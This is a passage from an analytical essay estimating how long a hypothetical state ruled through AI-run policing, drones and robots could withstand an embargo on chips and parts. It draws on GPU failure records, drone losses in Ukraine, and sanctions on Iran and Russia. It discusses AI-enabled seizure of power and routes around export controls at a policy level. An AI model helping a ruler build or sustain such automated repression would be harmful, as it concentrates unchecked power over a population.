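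AI can do much of the searching for software flaws. In a two-year competition that ended in August 2025, the American defence research agency DARPA had AI systems find and patch flaws in real open-source software without human help. According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old. A state with such a model would not need a foreign service to check its code. But any other government could run the same model on the same public software, and a government with a better model might find flaws that GLM-5.3 missed.

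Woodward and Rogoyski therefore call a model that trails the best ones "a floor, not parity". Much routine defence, such as sorting through records of network activity or deciding which patches to install first, does not need the best model. The owning state could probably keep out criminals and amateur hackers with an open-weight model and careful maintenance. Against a determined foreign intelligence service with newer models, it would have to rely more on keeping its police network separate from the internet. That is difficult when the network includes thousands of cameras, drones and robots in public places, because an intruder might get in through any of them.

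The maintenance would also bring back some of the ruler's dependence on people, which automation was meant to remove. Engineers who can install patches on the police network can also install harmful software, so a few of them could disable the whole force. The ruler could have a second team check every change, but patches would then take longer to reach the machines.

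## How quickly AI chips and data centres wear out

An AI model lasts as long as the regime keeps a copy, but the chips that run it eventually break. If foreign suppliers stopped selling new chips, how long the state could hold out would depend largely on how many of its 30,000 chips failed permanently each year. The best records suggest no more than a few per cent, which would give the ruler about a decade or longer before he ran short. Much higher figures mostly count chips that stopped briefly or that still worked when their owners replaced them.

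### Errors, dead chips and outdated chips

A temporary error, such as a flipped bit in a chip's memory, can crash a program, but the chip works normally after a restart. A permanent failure requires a repair or a new part. An obsolete chip still works, but its owner would make more money by replacing it with a newer one.

A company that rents out computing power has to worry about temporary errors, permanent failures and obsolescence. An isolated ruler would mainly worry about permanent failures. A temporary error might leave a few hundred cameras without analysis for an hour, and obsolescence would hardly affect him because he couldn't buy newer chips anyway.

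AI chips can quickly become obsolete for businesses. Kshirsagar, in *Lifespan of AI Chips*, reports that Nvidia's GB200 runs AI models four to five times as fast as the H100. The operator of a data centre with a fixed power supply therefore has good reason to replace H100s that still work. According to Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, the price of renting an H100 fell from more than $8 an hour at its peak to about $2.10 in December 2025. Once the rent no longer covers electricity and cooling, a company will switch the chip off.

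The ruler's calculation is different because electricity costs little compared with what he paid for the chips. On the Epoch AI figures given earlier, 20,000 H100s draw about 14 megawatts. Running them all year at $100 per megawatt-hour would cost about $12 million, compared with the $500 million he spent on them. He might also benefit when companies abroad replace their old chips, since used ones become cheaper and easier for smugglers to find.

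*Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites Meta's finding that about one in 1,000 of its machines corrupted data without reporting any error. If the owning state put eight accelerators in each server, it would have 3,750 servers, and about four of them might have this fault. The loss of computing power would be trivial, but the police might have trouble finding the faulty servers, because a wrong face match from one of them would look like any other mistake.

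### Interruptions in Meta's training run

The most widely quoted failure figures come from Meta's training of Llama 3, a large language model, in 2024. During 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times, or about once every three hours. Shilov, in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, reports that faults in the GPUs and the links between them caused 148 of these interruptions, and faults in their high-bandwidth memory caused 72. If each of those 220 faults had killed a chip, the yearly loss would be

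220 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 9 per cent.

But few interruptions involve a dead chip. Training spreads a single calculation over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so a fault in one of them can halt the rest. Large clusters therefore stop often even when each part is reliable. *MCCL* (2026) gives the example of a 100,000-GPU cluster in which the link from each server to its network switch breaks once in five years on average. The first failure would probably stop the training job within half an hour. The police of the state that owns the chips would have less trouble with such faults, because they could run separate copies of a model on separate servers and lose only one copy at a time.

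Chips that interrupt a job can often be used again immediately. *Leto* (2026) reports that restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 per cent of failures in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, and 73 per cent in a study of a 256-GPU cluster. If those shares applied to Meta's 220 faults, the yearly rate would fall from 9 per cent to between 2.5 and 7 per cent. Even that is probably too high, because some of the remaining chips would have needed only a hardware reset. However, Meta's run lasted less than two months, so it is weak evidence of how often the same chips would fail at five years old.

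### Replacement records from two supercomputers

Counting the chips an operator replaced is a better way to learn how many die. Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025), in *Story of Two GPUs*, did this for Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois with 448 A100s and 608 H100s. They searched its logs for serious errors, merged repeated reports of the same error, and compared the results with records of users' jobs. The data cover 11.7 million GPU-hours, from 895 days of operation for the A100s and 146 days for the H100s.

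The A100s had 14,821 serious errors in that time, but the operators replaced only four chips, all because they would not start up. The H100s had 1,821 errors and two replacements, both due to memory faults. The operators therefore replaced about 0.4 per cent of the A100s and 0.8 per cent of the H100s a year. With so few cases, the true rates could plausibly be as high as 0.9 per cent for the A100s and 3 per cent for the H100s.

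Conditions at Delta were also fairly favourable. Before the study period began, the operators had tested the machine extensively and replaced faulty hardware. Serious errors were almost ten times as frequent during that testing as they were later. Liquid cooling kept the chips at an average of about 40°C, and they were busy only about half the time. A police force that ran its models day and night in badly cooled buildings should expect to lose more chips.

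Besides replacing chips that fail permanently, the regime would need spares because some working chips are always waiting for a restart or a check. An earlier version of the Delta study, *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025), estimates that each H100 server was available 99.3 per cent of the time and took an average of 2.2 hours to return to service after a failure. At that availability, the regime would need about 140 extra accelerators to keep 20,000 running. A training job that needs every chip at once requires a larger reserve. Cui and colleagues estimate 5 per cent for a month-long job on all 608 H100s.

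Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, ran for nearly seven years until its retirement in 2019, with 18,688 GPUs of much older models than Delta's. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) analysed more than 100,000 GPU-years of records from its six productive years and found that survival depended strongly on cooling, which came from cold air entering the bottom of each cabinet. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, reads from the study's survival curves that more than 95 per cent of the GPUs in the bottom cages lasted three years. After six years, over 90 per cent of the best-placed GPUs in those cages had survived, as had over 60 per cent of the worst-placed, equivalent to yearly losses of less than 2 per cent and about 8 per cent.

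Titan's overall record was worse because of one bad component. Wang, Oral and colleagues explain in *Learning from Five-year Resource-Utilization Data of Titan System* that the makers of the GPU boards had used the wrong kind of resistor. Silver sulphide formed on it until current could no longer pass, and the GPU stopped working permanently. Even idle GPUs failed this way if they had power. Failures began to rise in late 2015, peaked in 2016 and ended in early 2017.

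Min, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*, separated a supercomputer's GPUs by installation date. Of the 19,319 installed before 2016, 4,220 failed, with failures peaking when the GPUs were about three and a half years old. Very few of those installed later failed. Dividing 4,220 failures by 100,000 GPU-years gives a loss of roughly 4 per cent a year for the whole machine, including the effect of the defect.

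Oak Ridge could recover from the defect because it could obtain new hardware. The records cover more than 30,000 GPUs for a machine that held 18,688 at a time, so over 11,000 must have been replacements. A ruler under embargo could not get replacements. If a similar defect destroyed a fifth of the owning state's accelerators in one year, the state would have 24,000 left, only 4,000 above its minimum. A ruler who bought one model in a single order would be more vulnerable to such a defect than one with several models from different years.

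### The claim that GPUs last one to three years

Some commentators put the life of a data-centre GPU at one to three years, which would make an embargo far more powerful. Shilov's article in Tom's Hardware helped to spread this estimate by quoting a person described as a principal AI architect at Alphabet, Google's parent company, who said that GPUs in heavy use last a year or two, or three at most. The quotation came from an investor's social media account, and Shilov could not verify the architect's name.

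Goedecke traces the quotation to what looks like a paid interview, arranged by a company that sells insiders' answers to investors. The architect introduced the estimate with "I think", and an expert in that position has a reason to sound more certain than the evidence allows. BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* builds on the same quotation. So does Kshirsagar, who combines it with evidence about obsolescence and concludes that technical analyses "have converged" on one to three years. All three articles rely on the same anonymous estimate for physical wear.

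According to Goedecke, however, Google has said that some of its TPUs, accelerators it designs itself, were still running at full utilisation after eight years. In February 2026 Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, said that the company had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. Fintool's *AWS CEO Matt Garman* (2026) adds that Amazon had sold out of computing time on those servers.

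Neither company gave a failure rate. Google's old TPUs may be the few survivors of a large batch, and Amazon may have put new chips into old servers. But if chips lasted three years at most, Google would have no eight-year-old TPUs, and Amazon would have needed an enormous stock of spare A100s, because Nvidia stopped making them in 2024. Together with Titan's records, the companies' statements are good evidence against a three-year maximum, but they don't show whether the yearly loss is 1 per cent or 5 per cent.

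### Breakdowns that need the manufacturer

IBM has reported much higher failure rates than Delta's. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience with two AI clusters, where 2 to 5 per cent of hardware failed each month and many failures needed repair by the vendor. Without repairs, those rates would disable between a fifth and almost half of the equipment in a year.

IBM could get its hardware repaired, so its figures overstate its permanent losses. But after a cutoff, the vendor would stop sending engineers and parts, and any fault the regime could not fix itself would become permanent. The regime might therefore lose chips several times as fast as an ordinary data centre with the same equipment.

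Dependence on outside repairers already slows some operators. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of about 2,000 accelerators where the time to repair a server depended mainly on when an outside firm could service the accelerator. The operators had automated most of the other work, and between March and July 2025 the share of hardware failures that their software handled without human help rose from 43 to 98 per cent. A ruler with few trusted technicians would welcome such software because it keeps the system running when a chip breaks, but he would still need someone to repair the chip.

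| Record | What it counts | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Delta, A100s | Chips replaced | 0.4% |
| Delta, H100s | Chips replaced | 0.8% |
| Titan, best-cooled GPUs | Chips that did not survive | Under 2% |
| Titan, whole machine | Failures, including a defect | About 4% |
| Meta, H100s | Interruptions due to GPUs or their memory | 9% |
| IBM | Hardware failures, many repairable by the vendor | 21–46% if nobody repairs them |

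Annual losses of 1 to 4 per cent seem most likely for an embargoed state with competent technicians and good cooling. For a state with worse conditions and no help from the vendor, 9 per cent is reasonable. Losses would reach about 25 per cent only if the regime could repair almost nothing.

### Holdout time at different loss rates

The formula that gave the holdout time of the ruler with 200,000 accelerators can turn these loss rates into years. For a stock of N, a minimum of M and a yearly loss of *f*, it is

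T = ln(N/M) ÷ −ln(1 − *f*).

The table applies it to a minimum of 20,000 and three sizes of stock.

| Yearly loss | 24,000 chips (1.2 times the minimum) | 30,000 chips (1.5 times) | 60,000 chips (3 times) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18 years | 40 years | 109 years |
| 4% | 4.5 years | 10 years | 27 years |
| 9% | 2 years | 4 years | 12 years |
| 25% | 8 months | 17 months | 4 years |

The longest times should not be taken literally, because no large AI cluster has run for even 20 years. The shorter ones are more informative. Suppliers who expected a 25 per cent annual loss would think they could disable the owning state in a year and a half. If the true figure were 4 per cent, they would have to maintain the embargo for ten years. The earlier examples assumed that the state lost 2,000 of its 30,000 accelerators a year. That is about 7 per cent in the first year, which is probably more than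 a careful regime would lose.

A small supply of new chips could prevent the shortage altogether. At the minimum, the state loses *f* × M accelerators a year, so it can stay at that level indefinitely if it replaces them. With M at 20,000, it needs 1,800 new chips a year at a 9 per cent loss, 800 at 4 per cent and 200 at 1 per cent. Smugglers could plausibly supply even 1,800 a year. Half that number would still extend the owning state's holdout time at a 9 per cent loss from four years to seven.

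### Ageing, gentler use and repair

The formula assumes that an old chip is no more likely to fail than a new one. Engineers usually expect a "bathtub curve", in which failures are common among new parts, then rare, then common again as parts wear out. Delta's errors fell sharply after the initial testing, and its GPUs showed no clear trend over the next two and a half years, so there was no visible rise from wear by then.

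If failures do rise with age, the long holdout times shrink considerably. If the owning state lost 2 per cent of its accelerators in the first year, 4 per cent in the second, 6 per cent in the third and so on, it would fall below its minimum in less than six years, compared with 20 years at a constant 2 per cent. Starting with 60,000 chips would extend this only to between nine and ten years, because the extra chips would be ageing too. Most of the available data come from young clusters, so they could make a regime look more secure than it is.

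The ruler could slow the wear by cooling his chips better, limiting their power or leaving them idle more often. Titan's records show how much cooling matters. Cloud companies avoid leaving chips idle because an idle chip earns nothing, but a ruler with more chips than he needs could do so.

The ruler could also keep surplus chips unplugged. If the state runs only the 20,000 accelerators it needs and stores another 10,000, an annual loss of 9 per cent uses up 1,800 spares a year, so the spares last five and a half years. If it ran all 30,000 from the start, it would have enough for only a little over four years. With 60,000 chips, unplugging the surplus would let the state hold out for 22 years instead of 12. Each replacement would also be nearly new when it went into service. These estimates assume that chips keep well in storage, but there is little evidence either way. Titan's defective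 boards failed even when idle, but only with the power on, so unplugged spares might have been less likely to fail.

Repair would lower the loss rate. Technicians could take fans, connectors and circuit boards from one broken server to fix another. If they got half of the dead accelerators working again, a 9 per cent loss would become 4.5 per cent, and the owning state's holdout time would double to almost nine years. A skilled technician with a soldering iron and good resistors could plausibly replace a bad resistor like Titan's.

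Memory faults are much harder to repair, because the maker puts high-bandwidth memory in the same package as the processor. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reproduces a ByteDance classification of faults in clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs, in which memory errors make up 38.9 per cent. Delta's H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per chip as its A100s. Each chip has a small reserve of spare memory rows to replace faulty ones, but the H100 has no more spare rows than the A100 despite having 2.4 times as much memory. Both of the H100s that Delta's operators replaced had failed in this way. If newer accelerators fail mostly from memory faults, the regime's workshops may repair fewer of them than their work on older GPUs would suggest.

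Workshops in China could repair chips better than any service a small state could build. They already fix Nvidia chips that the United States has banned from sale to China, so they have experience with the models an embargoed ruler would own. He could send them his broken accelerators and get some back repaired, or buy chips they had restored. To cut him off, suppliers would therefore have to block spare parts and repairs as well as new chips. China's government would have to help stop the workshops, and it has little reason to enforce an American embargo.

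More efficient models could matter more than any of this, because they reduce the number of chips the state needs. At a loss of 9 per cent a year, half the chips are gone after a little over seven years. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given result about every eight months. Even a tenth of that pace would make up for the lost chips. However, the estimate is for training, and the savings in running a police system might be smaller. The state would also have to keep getting the better models, and its opponents could use the same progress to make policing harder.

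### Stockpiling before a cutoff

A ruler who expected an embargo could buy enough spares to outlast it fairly inexpensively. If he stored the spares unplugged and lost 9 per cent of his running chips a year, he would need 38,000 accelerators in total to last ten years and 56,000 to last twenty. The owning state already has 30,000, so it would need another 8,000 to last ten years, which would cost about $200 million at Epoch AI's price for an H100. If he kept all the chips running instead, he would need about 51,000 for ten years and 132,000 for twenty.

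Time may limit a ruler's stockpiling of spare chips more than money does, because he has to place the orders while suppliers will still sell. An order for twice as many chips as his country seems able to use may alarm them. A country already under export controls would need licences or smugglers. The spares also have to match his servers and software, and a stockpile sized only for wear would run out early if the minimum force he needed rose.

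A supplier that wanted to keep its leverage could therefore ration its sales instead of refusing them. If it sold the owning state 24,000 accelerators and then only replacements, the regime would have a working system but could hold out for only two years without new supplies, at a 9 per cent loss. The supplier could also demand each failed chip back before delivering a new one, which would prevent the regime from inventing failures to build a reserve or keeping broken chips for parts. This policy has the same moral problem as renting computing power to a repressive ruler.

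### Power, cooling and network parts

Working accelerators also stop if the power supplies, fans, pumps, cables or switches around them fail and the regime has no replacements.

The network parts seem to last well. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures from the Chinese cloud company Alibaba showing that 0.057 per cent of the links between servers and switches failed each month, or about 0.7 per cent a year. Critical errors or crashes affected 0.051 per cent of switches a month, though some of those switches presumably worked again after a restart. Losing a switch is more serious than losing a link because it can disconnect a whole rack of servers, so Alibaba connects each server to two switches.

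Several modest loss rates can add up. If the owning state lost 3 per cent of its accelerators a year, 0.7 per cent of its network links, and another 5 per cent of its capacity to broken power supplies, fans and pumps that it could not replace, its yearly loss would be about 8.5 per cent. Its holdout time would then be four and a half years, compared with 13 if only the chips failed. The 5 per cent is an assumption, but it shows how a ruler who stockpiled accelerators without these other parts might still run short of computing power.

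Cooling is especially important because chips may fail faster in a data centre that gets too hot. If pumps failed one by one, the ruler could shut down some servers to protect the rest, which would immediately reduce his AI workforce, or let them all run hotter and lose more accelerators later.

Suppliers would find it hard to exploit this weakness, though. Factories in many countries make pumps, fans, cables and power supplies for ordinary buildings and computers, and a regime could adapt these if it could not get the exact part. It could also buy a ten-year supply for far less than the accelerators cost. An embargo on such parts would work mainly against a ruler who had not prepared, and would need the cooperation of many more governments than an embargo on chips.

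## How quickly drones and robots run short of spare parts

The regime would probably run short of working drones and robots before it ran short of chips, because motors, joints and batteries wear out with use and people can shoot the machines down. The timing would depend mostly on whether the machines were fighting an army or patrolling an unarmed population, and on how many cheap spare parts the ruler had stockpiled. Embargoes on aircraft parts have shrunk Iran's fighter force and Russia's airline fleet over several years without grounding either.

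### How long the machines last

Small drones need new parts after a few hundred hours of flight. DJI advises owners of its professional drones to replace common parts after 400 flight hours or a year, and motors after 600 hours or 18 months. Vertiq's *Service Life and Maintenance Recommendations* recommends inspecting drone motors every 20 flight hours for worn bearings and unusual noise. Batteries wear out sooner. Sentera's *Battery* lists an expected life of 200 to 500 charges for lithium-polymer batteries, the type most small drones use.

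Suppose each of the owning state's 6,000 drones makes four half-hour flights a day. Each drone would reach 600 flight hours in ten months, and the fleet would use up between 17,500 and 44,000 batteries a year. Batteries also deteriorate in storage, so the ruler could not buy a twenty-year supply. Drones that land and recharge themselves in a dock need fewer operators, but the dock also needs maintenance. The manual for one such system (DJI, 2024) lists parts that wear out in both the dock and the aircraft.

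Large military drones can be in poor condition even after little use. Small Wars Journal describes a fleet of 54 that cost £1.2 billion, flew only 146 hours on live operations, and had just 11 working aircraft when it was retired. That number doesn't separate worn-out aircraft from neglected ones, so it is a poor guide to service life.

Field trials have shown that four-legged robots can cope with rough ground, but not how many years they last. *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* describes five field campaigns and judges the hardware mature enough for branches, mud and undergrowth. Battery life limits how long the robots can patrol. According to *Spot Specifications*, Boston Dynamics' robot walks for about 90 minutes on a full charge and needs about 50 minutes to recharge to 80 per cent. It could therefore walk at most about 60 per cent of the time, so the owning state's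 minimum of 1,000 working robots would put at most about 600 on the street at once.

*The STRANDS Project* (2016) measured how long robots could work without unplanned help from an expert. The longest run, by a security robot in 2015, lasted 28 days and ended when the motors stopped responding to commands. A firmware update later fixed the fault. A regime cut off from its supplier might be unable to write such an update, even if it had plenty of spare motors.

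Humanoid robots are too new for anyone to know how long they last. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes a robot that ran for more than 1,250 hours over 11 months in a car factory, equal to about seven weeks of continuous patrol. The company reports few hardware failures and says the forearm failed most often, but it gives no count. It has since retired that whole generation of robots. According to Assembly Magazine, Figure also did not share data on how well the robots met their performance goals.

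Agility Robotics, another American maker, assumes in its company filing that its Digit humanoid will last five years (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*). Digit robots had worked a combined 65,000 hours at nine sites, less than eight years of continuous work for one machine, so nobody has properly tested that assumption. Sankar (2026), in *Agility Robotics*, reads a $2.8 million write-down in the same filing as a sign that earlier models left service before five years. He also calculates that software and maintenance for one robot cost about $15,000 a year, a tenth of what it costs to build.

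If the owning state's 1,500 ground robots each lasted five years, and their ages were evenly spread, 300 would need replacing each year. Without replacements, the fleet would fall below 1,000 after 20 months.

Fixed cameras and sensors should last much longer than drones and robots, since most have few moving parts and run on mains power. There seem to be no good public failure records for a large surveillance network, so any figure for how long they last would be a guess.

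### Losses in war and in policing

The war in Ukraine shows how quickly an army can lose its drones. Jack Watling, of the British think tank RUSI, reports that Ukraine lost 90 per cent of the drones it flew before July 2022, mainly to electronic warfare, which jams radio links and navigation. Quadcopters lasted three flights on average and fixed-wing drones six. Aviation Week's *Ukrainian Conflict Holds Lessons On Dispersal, Munitions* reports that the losses included the much larger Bayraktar TB2, which Ukraine then seems to have moved to coastal operations. In 2023 RUSI put Ukraine's losses at about 10,000 drones a month, according to Forces News.

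Later figures are larger but measure something different. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)* reports that Ukraine's forces used more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025. Many were first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers into a target, so the army used them up like ammunition.

One Ukrainian force's figures for January 2026 give a more useful loss rate for patrol drones. Its commander provided them, and Euromaidan Press published them in *Ukraine's drones flew three sorties per minute in January*. The force flew 140,677 sorties. It used up 37,054 first-person-view drones and 2,272 interceptors, most of which presumably flew once, and lost 2,055 night bombers and Mavics, which normally return. If each expendable drone flew one sortie, reusable drones flew the other 101,000 or so, and the force lost one in about every 50 flights. This estimate is rough because the commander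 may have left out other types of drone.

No police force seems to have published comparable loss figures, so the policing rates below are partly assumptions. The table uses the same holdout formula as for chips, with a fleet falling from 6,000 drones to 4,000 and four flights a day.

| Conditions | Loss rate | Holdout time |
|---|---|---|
| War, as in Ukraine in early 2022 | 1 in 3 flights | One flight per drone |
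| War, as estimated for January 2026 | 1 in 50 flights | 5 days |
| Policing against some jamming or gunfire (assumed) | 1 in 1,000 flights | 100 days |
| Policing with no spare motors | One motor failure per 600 hours | 4 months |
| Policing with spare parts, frequent crashes (assumed) | 20% a year | 22 months |
| Policing with spare parts, few crashes (assumed) | 5% a year | 8 years |

The four-month figure is probably too short, because DJI's replacement interval is likely to be cautious and many motors would run for longer. The ruler could also ground his 2,000 surplus drones and use their motors as spares. If every motor was new at the cutoff and lasted exactly 600 hours, the other 4,000 drones could fly for about 15 months. To keep them flying for ten years, the regime would need about 49,000 sets of motors, including those already in its drones. The motors are small and fairly cheap,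 and most come from China, so an American embargo would do little to stop a ruler from buying them in advance.

The holdout time depends heavily on resistance. A population that brought down one drone in every 1,000 flights, a twentieth of the estimated rate in Ukraine, would push the regime below its minimum in about three months. Foreign governments might therefore achieve more by smuggling jammers to the ruler's opponents than by blocking his supply of motors. The regime would presumably respond with arrests, and anyone using a jammer would be easy to find while it was on.

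### Iran's F-14s

Iran has kept American fighter jets flying for more than 40 years despite a US embargo. According to Michigan Public's *Airstrikes may have destroyed Iran's last F-14s, ending a long, strange saga* (2026), the shah's government received 79 F-14s in the 1970s, along with ten years of spare parts and American training for the pilots. After the 1979 revolution and the seizure of the American embassy, President Jimmy Carter imposed sanctions meant partly to keep F-14 parts out of Iran. Iraq invaded the following year.

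Iran at first tried to keep about 60 of the jets working, but Smithsonian magazine's *Persian Cats* reports that it had only 40 by 1984 and 25 by 1986. That is a loss of about 14 per cent a year. The decline then almost stopped, and a survey cited in The National Interest's *Made in USA* (2019) counted about 24 still in service in 2019. The aviation analyst Tom Cooper believes that about ten worked when the 2026 conflict began. Israel said in March that it had destroyed several on the ground, though Cooper thinks some of those were wooden decoys. All these counts are uncertain, and some estimates for the 1980s are lower.

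Iranian mechanics kept the best F-14s flying by stripping the others for parts. Iran also copied some parts and bought others through brokers and front companies. In 1985 American authorities arrested eight people in an investigation into F-14 parts allegedly stolen from the aircraft carrier USS *Kitty Hawk* for Iran. When the United States retired its last F-14s in 2006, it shredded them because it was worried about parts being smuggled.

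The embargo limited what Iran's F-14s could do. Iran stopped using their long-range Phoenix missiles in 1986 because it had run out of the batteries that powered them. It flew the jets sparingly, mostly to protect important sites such as its main oil terminal. But one or two F-14s could still make an Iraqi formation turn back, and Iran fought on until 1988. Its efforts to make its own parts also helped start its missile and drone programmes.

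Whether this embargo succeeded depends on how many jets Iran needed. If Iran had needed two thirds of its original 60, the same share that the owning state needs of its drones, its fleet would have fallen to the minimum by 1984. About 20 were enough to deter attacks, so Iran held out for decades. A police force can't economise in the same way, because a patrol drone has to fly to observe anything and flying wears it out, whereas an F-14 may deter an enemy while it sits in a hangar.

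### Russia's airliners and attack drones

Russia's airlines are a closer comparison for a fleet of drones or robots in daily use. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments banned sales of aircraft and parts to Russia, and Boeing and Airbus ended their support. DW's *Sanctions* (2022) reported that the airlines were still operating nine months later, although some experts had expected commercial flying to collapse within two weeks.

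Russian airlines kept flying by the same means as Iran. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine, which has an interest in stressing Russia's difficulties, says that Russian carriers maintained more than 700 aircraft with parts imported through third countries or taken from other planes. AviTrader relays a Reuters report that Aeroflot, the state airline, was dismantling an Airbus A350 and taking equipment from several smaller jets. Aeroflot later obtained cargo planes solely to dismantle them, according to RBC-Ukraine.

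Friendly countries did not help at once. In March 2022 a Russian official said that Chinese suppliers were refusing to sell parts for fear of Western sanctions. By June, China's ambassador was saying that the suppliers were ready to sell, Fortune (2022) reported. A regime with no stockpile might be short of parts for a few months while its middlemen worked out which deals they could make without being penalised.

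Russian airlines have lost planes, but slowly. Russia's aviation chief said that they decommissioned 58 in 2024 and had 1,138 left, according to Odessa Journal's *Over the course of a year, Russian airlines have lost nearly 60*, a loss of about 5 per cent in a year. CargoForwarder Global's *Russia keeps grounding aircraft* reports that 37 of Aeroflot Group's 349 planes and 93 of other airlines' 322 were out of service in 2026. Together that is 19 per cent after four years, again about 5 per cent a year, although some of those planes would have been idle for maintenance anyway. RBC-Ukraine had cited an intelligence estimate that the fleet could shrink by more than half by 2026.

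Shortages have affected complicated aircraft most. S7, Russia's largest private airline, has parked 33 of its 104 jets, largely because the engines on its Airbus A320neos need overhauls abroad. Fewer than 60 of the country's 93 foreign wide-body airliners can fly. Safety has also worsened. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's airlines face growing crisis as sanctions strangle aircraft maintenance* reports 11 engine failures between 1 December 2024 and 20 January 2025, more than double the number in the previous two months. JBizNews' *Russia's Airlines Keep Flying as Shadow Parts Network Beats Sanctions* cites estimates that incidents are rising by about 25 per cent a year.

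A ruler would care much less about safety than an airline does, and could fly a drone until it crashed, since it carries no passengers. At Russia's rate of 5 per cent a year, the owning state's drones would last almost eight years. But airliners get far more careful maintenance than cheap drones, and a worldwide trade in used parts helps to keep airliners flying.

Controls on electronics have also failed to stop Russia from making drones in large numbers. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) reports 5,131 launches of these long-range drones that month, including more than 2,000 decoys. Investigators have repeatedly found Western chips in the wreckage. Ukraine's defence ministry says its forces destroyed more than 260,000 Russian drones of all kinds between January and about mid-August 2026, though UK Defence Journal notes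 that nobody has independently verified the figure.

Russia might have built even more drones without export controls, and it has an arms industry and a border with China that most states lack. But an AI-ruled state would need far fewer parts. If it lost 20 per cent of a fleet of 6,000 drones each year, it would have to replace 1,200, about as many as Russia launched in a week in December 2025. Suppliers have failed to keep ordinary chips from Russia even though it is at war with their ally Ukraine, so they would probably also fail to keep them from a police force that is smaller and less closely watched.

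### The F-35

The F-35, an American stealth fighter that many allies fly, depends much more on its supplier than the F-14 did. No country that flies F-35s has lost American support, so the evidence comes from how the system works and what experts expect. In March 2025, after Washington paused military aid to Ukraine, European newspapers speculated that the jets contained a kill switch. The Pentagon denied it. Stacie Pettyjohn, an analyst quoted in Breaking Defense's *No, there's no 'kill switch'* (2025), agreed with the Pentagon but thought that losing spare parts, maintenance and network access would quickly hobble the jets.

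TWZ's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* reports that many of the jet's electronic components are sealed. The owner has to send them to approved facilities for repair, so its own mechanics never learn how to fix them. An American-controlled network manages the supply of parts and, before a mission, loads each jet with data on enemy air defences. American facilities help to prepare this data, and a jet without it could fly but would be easier to shoot down.

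Israel is the only buyer that negotiated the right to run its jets outside the network, install its own software and do its own heavy maintenance, but it still needs parts from abroad. In February 2026 a Dutch official suggested that other buyers might alter the software without permission, which he compared to jailbreaking a phone (Aviation A2Z, 2026), but this would not supply them with spare parts.

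Even with full American support, F-35s are often unavailable. *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), a report by the American government's audit office, GAO, found that the share of time the American jets could perform at least one of their missions fell from 67 per cent in 2021 to 44 per cent in 2025. The problems included parts shortages and heavy reliance on contractors. If the owning state's 6,000 drones were available 44 per cent of the time, it would have 2,640 on an average day, well below its minimum even before an embargo began.

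Small drones are far simpler than stealth fighters, so their availability should be much better. But a supplier could build the same dependence into a police drone by sealing its electronics and requiring it to connect to the maker's network. A cutoff would then do its damage in weeks or months, whereas the F-14 embargo took years. Buyers notice such terms, and Portugal and Canada both said in March 2025 that they were reconsidering their choice of fighter. A ruler who planned to depend on drones for his survival would have even more reason to choose a simpler model that his own workshops could repair.

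### Who would do the repairs

Iran and Russia both had thousands of human mechanics, and an AI-ruled state might not, so the two countries' record may make such a state look more durable than it would be. Access to foreign brokers would differ less, because brokers sold parts to Iran for money and would presumably sell to a ruler with robot police on the same terms.

Iran's experience suggests that skilled people can be scarcer than parts. *Persian Cats* attributes the fall in working F-14s to hard flying and a lack of qualified maintenance staff, and rejects the common view that a shortage of spare parts was the cause. Farzin Nadimi, an analyst quoted by Michigan Public, gives parts more weight and says Iran used them up very quickly. Both agree that the air force lost expertise because of the revolution. Many technicians left with the Americans, and the new regime jailed some of those who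 stayed and murdered several. When war with Iraq began, the regime had to bring back pilots it had purged.

A police drone fleet would need few people to maintain it. The owning state's 6,000 drones would need about 22,000 services a year on DJI's schedule and about 219,000 motor inspections on Vertiq's advice. About 80 full-time technicians could do all of this if a service took four hours and an inspection fifteen minutes. Crash repairs and the ground robots might raise the number to several hundred. The ruler could pay them well and watch them closely, which he could not do so easily with tens of thousands of police officers.

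But these technicians could refuse to work, as soldiers can refuse to fire, though their refusal would take effect much more slowly. A ruler whose soldiers won't shoot at a crowd may lose the capital that day. If technicians strike, the drones keep flying until their parts fail, so he would have weeks or months to threaten the strikers or train replacements. The technicians could do damage faster through sabotage, or less noticeably by reporting good motors as worn out.

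An embargo would strengthen the position of the technicians who repair the drones and robots. While new parts keep arriving, a technician only has to swap one module for another, which a replacement could learn in weeks. Once the parts stop, technicians have to rebuild motors, test salvaged batteries and adapt components from other machines. Fewer people can do that, so the ruler can't easily dismiss or imprison them. By cutting off parts, foreign suppliers could increase the power of a few hundred people inside the country, even if the drone fleet never fell below the minimum the ruler needs.

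Repair robots would free the ruler from his technicians but not from his suppliers, because the robots would need spare parts of their own. The robots imagined in *AI-Enabled Coups* could presumably do repairs, but existing robots have done much narrower work. Figure's robot at BMW repeatedly placed identical sheet-metal parts to within 5 millimetres, whereas a repair shop under embargo would deal with a different fault each time. That robot's forearm failed more often than any other part, and a repair robot would need its forearms for almost every task.

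## How far such a state could make its own hardware

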